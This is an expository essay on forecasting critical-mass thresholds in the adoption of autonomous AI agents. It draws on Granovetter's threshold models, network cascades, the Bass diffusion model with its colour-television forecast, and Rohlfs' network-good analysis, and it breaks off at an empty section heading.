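# Forecasting critical-mass thresholds in the adoption of autonomous AI agents

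## What is being forecast: adoption, default, mandate and critical mass

AI agents are computer programs, built on language models, that plan and take actions toward a goal with little step-by-step supervision. Sociologists, economists and marketing researchers have long modelled how new products and habits spread, and many of their models include a level of use beyond which adoption continues by itself. Asking whether anyone can identify that level for AI agents in advance requires careful terms, because "most firms use agents" and "no firm can do without them" are separate claims that could come true many years apart.

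### Agents and chatbots

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the two best-known company definitions. OpenAI emphasizes the result, calling agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasizes control, with the language model directing its own steps and tool use.

A chatbot returns text and leaves any further action to the user. It can suggest flights to Lisbon, for example, while an agent with a browser and a payment card can buy the ticket. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, requires an agent to keep a memory between sessions, plan in several steps, call outside tools, and act without a person approving each step.

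Chatbots in this sense lack the memory and the tools, and ordinary automation, such as a script that forwards invoices every Friday, lacks the language model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that a chatbot usually does harm through a user who acts on its output, while an agent can do harm directly.

The line between chatbots and agents is less clear in products. The Index included only systems that could make at least three tool calls on their own and change things on a computer, not just read them. Thirty products qualified, and 12 of them are chat applications with agentic tools added, so the same product can work as either a chatbot or an agent.

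Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user and treats that role as a design decision, since a developer can build the same model and tools into an agent that waits for instructions or one that runs alone. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, makes a similar distinction between an agent's tools, which determine what actions it can take, and its configuration, which determines how far it proceeds without being prompted. A survey that asks only whether a firm uses agents would not capture these differences, because a firm whose staff approve every action and a firm whose agent runs overnight without approval would both answer "yes".

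### Five things "everyone uses it" can mean

Office e-mail is old enough that its whole course is familiar, and it keeps the next few terms apart.

*Adoption* is the share of a stated population that uses a technology at all, so anyone who sends a single e-mail counts as an adopter of e-mail. The population has to be stated because the share depends on it. A company might have 90 per cent adoption among office staff but 40 per cent when warehouse staff are included.

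*Depth of use* is how much of an adopter's activity runs through the technology. A manager who sends one e-mail a week and dictates forty memos has adopted e-mail, but with very little depth. Survey headlines often leave depth unspecified. For example, Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents, about the weakest sense of adoption.

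A technology is the *default* when people use it unless they act to avoid it. For example, payslips arrive by e-mail unless an employee asks for paper. A *mandate* is a rule by a government, employer or customer that penalises not using the technology, such as a personnel office's refusal to accept leave requests on paper. A technology has become *infrastructure* when other people's systems rely on it, so that removing it breaks them. Banks and shops send password resets by e-mail, so someone who gives up e-mail loses access to accounts unrelated to correspondence.

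These states need not occur in that order. An employer can mandate e-mail on the day it installs the server, when adoption is zero. A default can also hide shallow use, as when all staff have an address but half never open the inbox. So even an accurate forecast of adoption may not predict the other states well.

The *ceiling* is the share of the population that will eventually adopt, which may be well below 100%. E-mail is a *network good*, a product whose value to each user rises with the number of other users, as are fax machines and payment apps. In the same office example, three directors who answer only e-mail, whatever their colleagues do, form a *committed minority*. Once AI agents write some of the replies, the office becomes a *mixed population*, a group in which both people and AI agents make choices and respond to one another.

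### Granovetter's crowd

The idea of a tipping level comes from the way people in an office watch one another before they switch to a new technology. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the consequences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), with a riot as his example. A person's *threshold* is the share of others who must have acted before that person acts too, the point where the perceived benefits of joining overtake the perceived costs. For a technology, acting means adopting it.

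A threshold describes only behaviour. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or much want to do it, but joined in because they would have lost status by holding back. Similarly, a firm could have a low threshold for buying AI agents even if its managers privately doubt that agents are any good.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

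If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody in the square has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The change raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51.

Granovetter's point is that a newspaper would be wrong to describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker break a window, because the two crowds are almost identical. The second crowd doesn't riot because nobody in it has a threshold of 1. If a passer-by had talked one more person into joining the instigator, the two people with threshold 2 would have followed, and then everyone else.

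The full riot is fragile because, in the first crowd, when *n* people are rioting, exactly *n* + 1 are willing to riot. Losing that one extra person at any step stops the process. Granovetter shows how easily chance can do this. Suppose a city has the same even spread of thresholds, and crowds of 100 gather at random from its population. About 37 per cent of those crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14 per cent will contain one instigator and nobody with threshold 1. So in just over half of the crowds, either nobody riots or only one person does, although a perfectly representative crowd from the same city would riot in full.

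In Granovetter's model, a small change in a group can produce a very different collective outcome. That is discouraging for forecasters, though perhaps less so than it looks. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to individuals' behavior in the model and found that collective outcomes became less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so more predictable. Their explanation of why groups fail to act still starts from Granovetter's, but the sharp difference between his two crowds comes partly from assuming that people always follow their thresholds exactly.

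### The general rule and a worked case

The same reasoning works for any spread of thresholds. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the population that has adopted by period *t*. Let *F*(*r*) be the fraction of people whose threshold is at most *r*. If 60 per cent have adopted today, then tomorrow's adopters are exactly the people whose thresholds are 60 per cent or lower. So

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

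Adoption comes to rest where the rule returns the same share it started from, that is, where *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Take *F*(*r*) = 3*r*² − 2*r*³ as an illustration. It describes a population whose thresholds bunch around the middle: about 69 per cent of people have thresholds between 25 and 75 per cent, and almost nobody is ready to go first. Setting 3*r*² − 2*r*³ equal to *r* and factoring gives *r*(2*r* − 1)(*r* − 1) = 0, so the resting points are 0, 1/2 and 1. They behave very differently if something nudges the population off them. Here is the share of adopters, in per cent, from three starting points:

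| Period | Start at 45 | Start at 50 | Start at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| 2 | 38.9 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| 3 | 33.6 | 50.0 | 66.4 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 50.0 | 82.9 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 50.0 | 92.3 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 50.0 | 98.3 |

At 45 per cent adoption, only 42.5 per cent of people have thresholds at or below that level, so some adopters quit, which makes the technology less attractive to others, who quit in turn. At 55 per cent the reverse happens and adoption grows. The slope of *F*, which is 6*r* − 6*r*², determines whether a small gap from an equilibrium grows or shrinks. At one half the slope is 1.5, so a gap of one point grows to about one and a half points in the next period and to more than two in the period after. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small gaps shrink almost to nothing. A population that starts at 2 per cent adoption,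 for example, falls to about 0.1 per cent one period later. So 0 and 1 are stable, and 1/2 is the *critical mass*, the share of adopters above which adoption keeps growing unaided and below which it falls back.

A threshold belongs to one person or firm, but in everyday speech people also use the word for critical mass, which belongs to a whole population. This causes much confusion. In the worked case, the critical mass can be one half even if no one's threshold is exactly one half.

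The rule assumes that people can drop the technology as freely as they took it up, which suits a monthly subscription better than a rebuilt accounting department. It also doesn't explain how a population with almost no people who would adopt unprompted ever gets to 50 per cent. That takes something outside the rule, such as a subsidy, a free trial or an employer's order. Granovetter begins with nobody acting and follows the chain of adoption to wherever it first stops. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing at about the same time, considered all the levels at which adoption could settle, and Brian Krauth's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* gives as his main finding that there may be several. Schelling's approach is probably more useful for a technology with well-funded sellers, since they can pay to move the starting point.

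Adoption can also jump because something other than the current share changes. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, call a jump a direct tip when an earlier gradual change in the same variable causes it, as when the share in the worked case creeps from 49 to 51 per cent. In a contextual tip, the gradual change happens in another variable. In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and the curve slowly widens while the average stays fixed. The final number of rioters climbs to about six, then leaps to nearly 100 as the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. A pollster who tracked only the average threshold would have seen no change. Cheaper or more reliable AI agents could shift thresholds in this way while adoption figures still look flat.

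### Who watches whom

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone sees everyone else. Real people and firms watch a few others and give some of them more weight. Granovetter works through an example in which friends count double. A person with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 are rioting. If all of them are strangers, the person stays out. If 20 of the crowd are friends and 15 of those friends have joined, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins.

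*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) assumes that people respond only to their own contacts, and that each person adopts when a given fraction of those contacts has adopted. With a threshold of 20 per cent, someone with five contacts adopts as soon as one contact does, while someone with fifty contacts waits for ten. A single innovator can therefore set off only the people for whom one contact is enough, whom Watts calls early adopters. An innovation spreads widely when the early adopters are linked to one another in a cluster that runs through the network. If they are scattered among people who are harder to move, adoption stops with them. How the early adopters are connected may matter more than the number and quality of the innovators.

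Watts then simulated networks of 10,000 people, each starting with one adopter. When everyone's threshold was 18 per cent of their contacts, large cascades occurred only if people had, on average, between roughly one and six contacts. Networks with fewer contacts per person break into disconnected pieces, and in networks with more, a single adopter is too small a share of anyone's contacts to reach the threshold.

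Forecasting is difficult near the upper edge of that range. Almost every start dies out at once, but very rarely one that looks like all the others reaches nearly everyone. In one set of 1,000 trials near this edge, it happened once. A long record of failed launches would therefore be weak evidence that the next one will fail. Watts acknowledges that random networks are a crude stand-in for real ones, so the figure of six contacts should not be applied to real networks. The qualitative lesson still applies, though. A national adoption rate of 10 per cent might mean one industry at 80 per cent and the rest near zero, or 10 per cent everywhere, and adoption could develop quite differently in the two cases.

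### Inflection points and round numbers

An *inflection point* is the moment when adoption grows fastest. Journalists and executives often use the phrase to mean a critical mass, but the two can be far apart. In the worked case, the critical mass is 50 per cent, while growth per period, *F*(*r*) − *r*, is largest when *r* is about 79 per cent. The outcome is therefore settled long before growth peaks.

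Some adoption curves have an inflection point but no critical mass. In the logistic curve, the standard symmetrical S-shape, growth in each period is proportional to the share who have adopted times the share who have not. That product is positive at every level between zero and the ceiling, so adoption never falls back. Phillips, Hwang and Limprayoon (2016) collect several such results in *Inflection points and industry change*. The Bass model, a forecasting tool in which some buyers decide alone and others imitate, can be read as having a tipping point, but it comes early and far from the inflection. If the model also includes a term for people who actively resist the product, one tipping point falls at or near the inflection. Whether the two coincide depends on the model, so an observed inflection does not by itself show that adoption has passed a critical mass.

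Round-number milestones are even weaker. The entry on *critical mass* in the Wiley Encyclopedia of Management (2014) reports that network products reach critical mass at 10 to 20 per cent of the population, and that this appears as inflection points on the demand curve. The range may be a fair summary of past network industries, but the threshold model does not support using it as a rule for a new product. In that model, critical mass depends on how thresholds are distributed. It is two people out of 100 in Granovetter's second crowd and half the population in the worked case.

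### What a usable forecast must specify

Critical mass depends on adopters responding to one another, but they may all be responding to the same event. Granovetter takes an example from Max Weber: when a shower begins, people on a street open their umbrellas at about the same time, reacting to the rain and hardly at all to each other. The threshold model has in effect failed where nearly everyone's threshold is 0 or 100 per cent. The release of a much better AI model could have a similar effect to the rain. If thousands of firms adopt agents in the same quarter because the software has started to work, the curve will be steep even without a critical mass.

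No one can determine thresholds in advance with confidence, because they are dispositions that show only when people act. Granovetter reports that a researcher named Dozier tried to get around this problem using data on when women in 23 Korean villages first took up family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier estimated how thresholds related to personal characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When the estimates explained more than about half the variation in thresholds, the threshold method did far better than ordinary regression, and many predictions came close to the true figure. Below that level it did worse. The test was not quite a forecast, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period began.

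A threshold forecast for agents would look like this, with invented figures. Once 30 per cent of American firms with 10 to 250 employees let an agent place orders without a person approving each one, the share will pass 70 per cent by the end of 2029 without any new subsidy or legal requirement. If the share is still below 30 per cent when introductory discounts end in 2027, it will shrink.

The forecast specifies the population, so nobody can switch afterwards to large technology companies. It also specifies the share and the behaviour being measured. That behaviour is a yes-or-no decision, as the model requires. Depth of use is a matter of degree, so it needs a cutoff before the model's rule applies, and a forecast about defaults has to specify whose decision sets the default. The date stops the forecaster from waiting indefinitely for the forecast to come true. The clause about subsidies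 and legal requirements prevents mandated adoption from being counted as unaided growth.

"Half of all firms will use agents by 2028" specifies a population, a share and a date, and it may be a good adoption forecast. But it could come true without any critical mass, because it does not predict that adoption will tend to shrink below some threshold and grow above it. The prediction about shrinking is harder to test, since it requires cases where adoption stalled and fell. A single population that climbs smoothly from 1 to 80 per cent cannot provide them. Either it had no critical mass above 1 per cent, or something outside pushed it past the threshold. Several industries or regions that start at different levels, some falling back and others continuing to grow, could show roughly where the threshold is.

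## Colour televisions: forecasting from early sales

A company with a new product usually has sales from only one market over a few years, and must guess the rest of the curve from those. American makers of colour televisions were in this position in 1966. According to Time's *Color TV Blue*, they sold 2.7 million sets in 1965 and 4.7 million in 1966, and expected to sell more than 7 million in 1967. The analyst Ward (1966), in *The Color Television Industry*, projected 6.5 to 7.0 million sets for 1967 and thought smaller, cheaper models could push sales higher after that.

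Frank Bass, a marketing professor at Purdue University, thought the boom in colour television sales was nearly over. In 1966 he did some rough calculations and forecast that sales would peak in 1968 at about seven million sets or a little less, according to *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998), a profile on the website of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Manufacturers had built capacity for fourteen million. Bass remembered angry letters and phone calls, and some people on Wall Street who were "especially nasty". His method became the standard way to predict sales of a new product.

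### How the model works

Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, starts from the assumption that the time at which someone first buys a product depends on how many people already have it. Let *m* be the ceiling, counted here as the number of people who will eventually buy, and let *F*(*t*) be the share of those people who have bought by time *t*. Someone who has not yet bought does so at a rate of *p* + *qF* per year. Since 1 − *F* of the eventual buyers are still waiting,

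d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*).

The coefficient *p* represents influences from outside the group of buyers, such as advertising, and *q* represents influences from existing buyers, such as word of mouth, imitation and peer pressure. In 1990, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann pooled 213 published applications of diffusion models and found averages of *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. With those values, the remaining eventual buyers buy at a rate of 3 per cent a year at launch, and 22 per cent a year once half of all eventual buyers own the product.

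To solve the equation, collect the terms in *F* on one side and integrate from launch, when *F* = 0. This gives

(*p* + *qF*) / (*p*(1 − *F*)) = *e*^((*p* + *q*)*t*),

and solving for *F* gives

*F*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−(*p* + *q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)*e*^(−(*p* + *q*)*t*)).

Yearly sales are *m* times d*F*/d*t*. The product (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*) is a parabola in *F* with its top at *F* = 1/2 − *p*/(2*q*). At that share the left side of the first expression equals *q*/*p*, so sales peak at

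*t** = ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*).

With the average values, sales peak about 6.2 years after launch, when 46 per cent of eventual buyers have bought. About 11 per cent of eventual buyers buy in the peak year. After that, each remaining person is still more likely to buy than before, but sales fall because fewer people remain. Sales can therefore drop even if nothing goes wrong with the product, which is why Bass could forecast a slump while sales were booming.

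Doubling the ceiling *m* doubles sales in every year but does not change the date of the peak.

### What happened to the television forecast

The INFORMS profile reports that colour sales peaked in 1968, as Bass had predicted, and that some manufacturers went out of business. The sales records support part of this. The table combines shipments and imports from a U.S. International Trade Commission report with household ownership from LaPadula's 1973 Bell Laboratories study, *Color Television Market Penetration Dynamics*.

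| Year | US-made colour sets shipped (millions) | Imports (millions) | Households with colour television (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 4.4 | n/a | 9.0 |
| 1967 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| 1968 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 22.8 |
| 1969 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 30.4 |
| 1970 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 37.4 |
| 1971 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 45.3 |
| 1972 | 6.9 | 1.3 | n/a |
| 1973 | 7.6 | 1.4 | n/a |

Shipments of American-made sets did peak in 1968 and then fell for two years. Including imports, the 1968 total was about 6 million sets, some way below Bass's figure but much closer to it than to the industry's capacity. Ward's projection for 1967 was too high by at least 1.5 million sets. The date of the peak is a little less certain when imports are included, because an earlier report by the U.S. International Trade Commission puts total supply at 6.0 million sets in 1968 and 6.1 million in 1969.

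By 1971 shipments had passed the 1968 level, and in 1973 they were 42 per cent above it. These shipments alone do not refute the forecast. *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketing students, explains that the model forecasts first purchases, and by the early 1970s some buyers were replacing an old set or adding a second one.

Household ownership is a better check, since a second set does not change it. Between 1966 and 1971, ownership rose by successive annual increases of 6.6, 7.2, 7.6, 7.0 and 7.9 percentage points. So first-time buying stopped accelerating at about the time Bass predicted, which is what manufacturers needed to know. But it then held roughly steady until at least 1971, whereas a Bass curve falls after its peak.

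A 1968 peak also implies a ceiling that looks too low. About 27 per cent of households owned a colour set in the middle of that year. If this was 46 per cent of the eventual total, as the average *p* and *q* imply, the ceiling would be a little under 60 per cent of households, but colour television eventually reached nearly every American home. Bass's forecast was good on timing and fair on the size of the peak, but would have been a poor guide to how far the technology would spread.

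### Why every product succeeds in the model

The Bass model has no critical mass. When *p* is above zero, the rate of adoption, (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*), is positive at every share below 100 per cent of the ceiling, so adoption keeps growing until it reaches the ceiling. The early tipping point that Phillips and colleagues read into the model is a change of pace, since adoption rises on both sides of it.

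A small *p* delays adoption but doesn't stop it. With *q* = 0.38, cutting *p* from 0.03 to 0.0001 moves the sales peak from 6.2 years after launch to about 21.7, but adoption still eventually reaches the same ceiling. The model can represent a failed product only with a low ceiling, which the forecaster has to get from another source.

Setting *p* to zero gives the logistic curve, d*F*/d*t* = *qF*(1 − *F*), which has no critical mass either. The odds of adoption, *F*/(1 − *F*), multiply by the same factor every year, so the logarithm of the odds is a straight line in time, which is convenient for forecasters. The economist Zvi Griliches used this property in 1957 to compare how fast farmers in different parts of the United States took up hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed. For each region he fitted a ceiling, a slope, and a date of origin.

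A logistic curve approaches zero but never reaches it, so it has no starting point. Griliches therefore dated the start of adoption in each region to when hybrid corn reached 10 per cent of its ceiling there. The 10 per cent mark is only a convention for measurement. Nothing in the fits suggests that farmers in a region stuck at 8 per cent would have gone back to the old seed.

Griliches then asked why the three numbers differed between regions, and found mostly economic reasons. Seed companies entered the more profitable markets earlier, which accounts for much of the difference in dates. Farmers adopted faster, and in larger numbers, where hybrid corn raised profits more. Adoption rose from 10 to 90 per cent in about four years in Iowa, but took much longer in parts of the South. He fitted his curves to real acreage figures for many regions, so they explain a good deal. But he chose the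 ceilings by trying values until the points fell on a straight line, and he could already see most of the curve, which a forecaster in year three cannot.

### Four years of data, two ceilings

To see why an early forecast is hard, write *S* for cumulative sales, so that *S* = *mF*. The Bass equation becomes

yearly sales = *pm* + (*q* − *p*)*S* − (*q*/*m*)*S*².

Plotting each year's sales against cumulative sales gives three coefficients that determine *p*, *q* and *m*. The textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* recommends roughly this method for estimating the curve from the first few periods of sales, and shows good fits for video recorders and answering machines.

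But once *pm* and *q* − *p* are known, the ceiling can be estimated only from the *S*² term, which is tiny while *S* is small. One invented product has the average coefficients, *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, and a ceiling of 100 million buyers. Another has *p* = 0.015, *q* = 0.34 and a ceiling of 200 million. The table gives their cumulative buyers in millions.

| Years after launch | First product | Second product |
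|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| 6 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| 8 | 65.2 | 81.0 |
| 10 | 81.3 | 117.7 |

For four years the two products are never more than 0.2 million apart, yet the second ends up with twice as many buyers, and its sales peak two and a half years later. Real sales records are not accurate enough to show a gap that small. The two Trade Commission reports differ by almost 0.4 million on the number of colour sets shipped in 1966.

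Van den Bulte and Lilien showed in 1997 that Bass model estimates from real data are biased in a consistent direction. They fitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. When observed adoption rose by 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 per cent and the estimated *q* fell by about 10 per cent. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last date in the data. The same drift appeared in simulated data with known true values, so at least part of it comes from the fitting rather than from changes in the market. Someone who fits the model early will therefore tend to overestimate imitation and underestimate how much the market can still grow.

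According to the course page for an *Innovation, New Products, and Diffusion Seminar*, data from before the peak constrain the parameters only weakly, so forecasts are least reliable when they would be most useful. This uncertainty matters more for the ceiling than for the peak date. In the invented example, the two peaks come 6.2 and 8.8 years after launch, a difference that would inconvenience a factory planner. The difference between 100 and 200 million buyers could determine whether the product is optional or universal.

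### Imitation, income and price

Even a perfect fit would not show why people adopted. The coefficient *q* measures how adoption speeds up as the number of adopters grows. Researchers call it imitation, but other things that grow at the same time could also speed up adoption.

If the most that people would pay for a television follows a bell curve and the price falls steadily, a few rich enthusiasts buy first, then the large group in the middle, then the last reluctant households. Ownership follows an S-curve even though no one is influenced by a neighbour's purchase. In a 2009 paper on diffusion in mixed populations, the economist Peyton Young distinguished this kind of explanation from contagion, social pressure and learning from other people's results.

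LaPadula modelled the adoption of colour television using price and income, with no imitation between households. The rate at which households without a colour set buy one depends on the share of network programmes broadcast in colour and whether the household can afford the cheapest set. With three fitted parameters, the model stayed within 30 per cent of actual ownership from 1955 to 1971, while ownership rose from about one household in ten thousand to nearly half of households. It also reproduced a slowdown between 1959 and 1963 and a revival when prices began to fall. LaPadula found that versions with peer-group contagion fitted slightly better, but not by enough to justify the extra parameters.

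Imitation may still have played a part, but seventeen years of national ownership figures could not separate its effect from those of cheaper sets and more colour programmes. LaPadula also tested the model by estimating its parameters from data up to 1965 and running it forward to 1971. Ownership stayed within the forecast's bounds, but the bounds were wide, and the run used actual prices, incomes and programming from the later years, which a forecaster in 1965 would not have known.

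Data on individuals can help, if they cover other influences on adoption, such as marketing. In the 1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel followed doctors in four American towns as they began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic. They concluded that doctors took it up from one another, and for decades this was a textbook case of social contagion. In 2001 Van den Bulte and Lilien reanalysed the records with figures on drug companies' advertising included, and the effect of colleagues disappeared.

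The cause of early growth matters more for forecasting a critical mass than for forecasting next year's sales. Suppose a company sells AI agents at a loss for two years. If buyers are copying one another, the discount might push adoption past a level from which it keeps growing at full price. If they are only responding to the price, many will leave when it goes up. Adoption could follow the same curve in both cases while the discount lasts.

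Young was more hopeful that the adoption curve could help identify the mechanism. Each mechanism makes adoption accelerate in a different pattern, as Young demonstrated with data on hybrid corn. The differences are clearest early on, when there are the fewest adopters to count.

### Replies from people who use the model

Defenders of the Bass model can accept much of this. The review *Diffusion of New Products* treats the model as an empirical regularity seen across many products, services and countries. Someone planning a factory may not need to know whether buyers copy their neighbours or wait for a lower price, as long as the sales curve has the usual shape. Bass reports in his abstract that the model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well for eleven consumer durables. Those predictions used historical data, so forecasting colour television sales was a harder test.

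The model can also produce a forecast without early sales. A forecaster takes *p* and *q* from similar past products and asks potential customers about the ceiling, which avoids the drift that Van den Bulte and Lilien found. *The Bass Model In Action*, a page of case histories, reports that the satellite broadcaster DirecTV made such a forecast in 1992, two years before its launch, and that it compared well with subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. It also reports that the US Department of Energy used the model for solar batteries in 1980. Starting from a survey of home builders, the department concluded that the technology was not yet good enough for early users to recommend and postponed a wide introduction, which may well have been sensible but left no forecast to check.

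Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that household products with a long gap between development and launch tended to have a lower *p* and a later peak. Because the gap is known at launch, including it improved forecasts early in a product's life. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* gives a method for estimating each parameter with a margin of error, and the method did better than ordinary least squares on eight products. The margin of error is useful mainly because it can show a client how uncertain the estimated ceiling is after only three years of data.

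These replies make a fair case for using the model to plan production, where the ceiling on sales is roughly known and the forecaster needs to predict their timing. They help much less with AI agents, because nobody knows which past product is the right comparison, and the ceiling is most of what people disagree about. A forecaster who borrows *p* and *q* from video recorders will get a curve that levels off at whatever ceiling they assumed.

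### Curve models for AI

Few models of AI adoption have used anything close to real adoption figures. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) lists some in its review. In 2020, Lee and Oh applied the Bass model to American AI patents, but patents count inventions rather than users. Dahlke and colleagues came closer in 2024, with a model adapted from epidemiology and data on more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

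*Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) is a thought experiment about replacing the buyers in a Bass simulation with characters played by language models. It includes no adoption data and no working simulation. If the characters decide by a rule, such as adopting once enough friends have, their conversations are unnecessary and the result is an ordinary simulation. If they decide through free conversation, it becomes very hard to see what caused the overall curve. Making the buyers more realistic would therefore not make *q* easier to interpret.

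Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, change the shape of the curve. They write the use of AI agents as the sum of a novelty effect that fades and a usefulness effect that builds up:

*A*(*t*) = *N*₀*e*^(−α*t*) + *U*(1 − *e*^(−β*t*)).

Here *N*₀ is the initial burst of curious users, *U* is the long-run level of useful adoption, and α and β are the rates at which the first fades and the second grows. If novelty fades faster than usefulness grows, and the initial burst is big enough, use dips before it recovers. With *N*₀ = 20 per cent, *U* = 60 per cent, α = 1 and β = 0.1 per year, use falls from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent after sixteen months, then climbs toward 60 per cent. The equation has no critical-mass threshold, but an observer at month sixteen could easily conclude that agents had failed to reach one.

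Alpay and Alpay compared their curve with rival curves on an artificial data series. They also report a 12-week test in which they randomly assigned 850 users to versions of a tool that were more or less deeply integrated into the software they already used. The estimated β was 0.12 for the least integrated version and 0.24 for the most integrated. This is decent evidence that integration speeds up useful adoption among existing users. Twelve weeks is too short to learn much about the long-run level *U*, and Alpay and Alpay warn that estimates of α and β become unstable when the data are cut off early.

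Roman and Bertolotti drop the fixed ceiling, which may be the more important change. Each technology *i* grows along a logistic curve, but its ceiling *uᵢ* rises whenever related technologies are more developed than it is:

d*yᵢ*/d*t* = *r yᵢ*(1 − *yᵢ*/*uᵢ*),

d*uᵢ*/d*t* = σ × (the total lead of its neighbours over *yᵢ*, or zero if they are behind).

The variable *yᵢ* can measure performance, production or demand, *r* is the technology's own growth rate, and σ sets how strongly its neighbours raise the ceiling. A technology can level off for years and then start growing again because a neighbour improved. Colour programming was such a neighbour for colour television. For AI agents, the neighbours might be better language models, or websites that agents can use without help.

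A moving ceiling also makes growth rates harder to interpret. If the ceiling rises by 4 percentage points a year and *r* is 0.5, adoption that has nearly caught up will also rise by about 4 points a year, staying about 8 points below the ceiling. That growth depends on how fast the related technologies are improving and is almost no help in estimating *r*. Someone who fits a fixed-ceiling curve will keep placing the ceiling just above the latest figure and then having to raise it. Van den Bulte and Lilien found the same pattern in cases where the ceiling had not moved. So if estimates of the ceiling for agents rise year after year, that could mean that the market is expanding or only that the earlier fits were bad.

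Roman and Bertolotti describe their study as theoretical and say they aim to capture only broad trends in data on microprocessors and language models. They ran the model on a simulated network of ten technologies, each linked to five others on average. In this first version of the model, the ceiling can never fall, so adoption never falls either, and there is again no critical mass.

They then add supply, demand and investment, and find that too much investment, or too strong a pull between technologies, produces irregular booms and busts. They compare this pattern with the rise and collapse of trading in non-fungible tokens, a type of digital collectible. Such a bust would reduce adoption, but it would be triggered by investment that had outgrown demand, and it could happen at any level of adoption.

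## Fax machines and India's mobile payments: products that need other users

A fax machine is worthless until somebody else has one, whereas a colour television is worth about the same to its owner whether or not the neighbours have one. One hundred fax machines have 9,900 possible one-way connections, and the next machine adds 200 more. A network good like this can fail even though nearly everyone would want it if nearly everyone else had it. AI agents that buy things have a similar problem, because they depend on shops and websites that will deal with them.

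Other users can matter even to someone who never contacts them. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, point out that buyers of a personal computer care how many other people buy similar machines, because more machines bring more software. Foreign car makers sold less at first because buyers knew that their repair networks were small.

### The start-up problem

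In a 1974 paper, Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, asked how a telephone company could launch a service, such as video calls, that nobody would want until other people had it. Schmalensee (2011) introduces a reprint of the paper in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* and recommends it for online services, whose customers can leave easily, as Bell's telephone renters could.

In the simplest version, people care how many others subscribe but not who they are. Each person would pay at most *w* dollars a month if the whole population subscribed, and *n* × *w* if only a share *n* did. Rohlfs assumed that *w* is spread evenly across people between 0 and 100. People with the highest *w* join first, so when a share *n* has joined, the last of them has *w* = 100(1 − *n*) and values the service at 100*n*(1 − *n*) dollars a month.

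At a price of $16, adoption can rest where 100*n*(1 − *n*) = 16, which is at 20 or 80 per cent. At 20 per cent, the last subscriber would pay $80 for a complete network but gets a fifth of one, worth $16 to them. At 80 per cent, the last subscriber would pay only $20 for a complete network but gets four-fifths of one, also worth $16. Adoption can also rest at zero, whatever the price.

A person joins once *n* × *w* reaches 16, so their threshold is 16/*w*. If everyone reconsiders once a month, the general threshold rule gives next month's share as 1 − 0.16/*n*. The critical mass is 20 per cent. A starting share of 21 per cent rises to 23.8, 32.8, 51.2, 68.8 and 76.7 in successive months and settles at 80, while a start of 19 per cent falls to 15.8 and then to zero.

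Cutting the price lowers everybody's threshold, and the critical mass falls with it:

| Monthly price | Critical mass (% of population) | Where adoption settles above it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 4 | 96 |
| $9 | 10 | 90 |
| $16 | 20 | 80 |
| $24 | 40 | 60 |
| $25 | 50 | 50 |
| Above $25 | none | no network lasts |

The last row is a little odd, because if everyone subscribed, three-quarters of them would value the service at more than $25. But the other quarter would leave, making the service worth less to those who stayed, so more would leave.

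A product that needs other users can lose them slowly at first. Suppose a seller whose customers make up 60 per cent of the population raises the price from $24 to $26. The share falls to 57 per cent in the first month and is still 48 per cent after five. Then the decline speeds up, and by the eleventh month no customers are left. An analyst who looked only at the first five months would probably report a mature product losing some customers.

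### Getting past the critical mass

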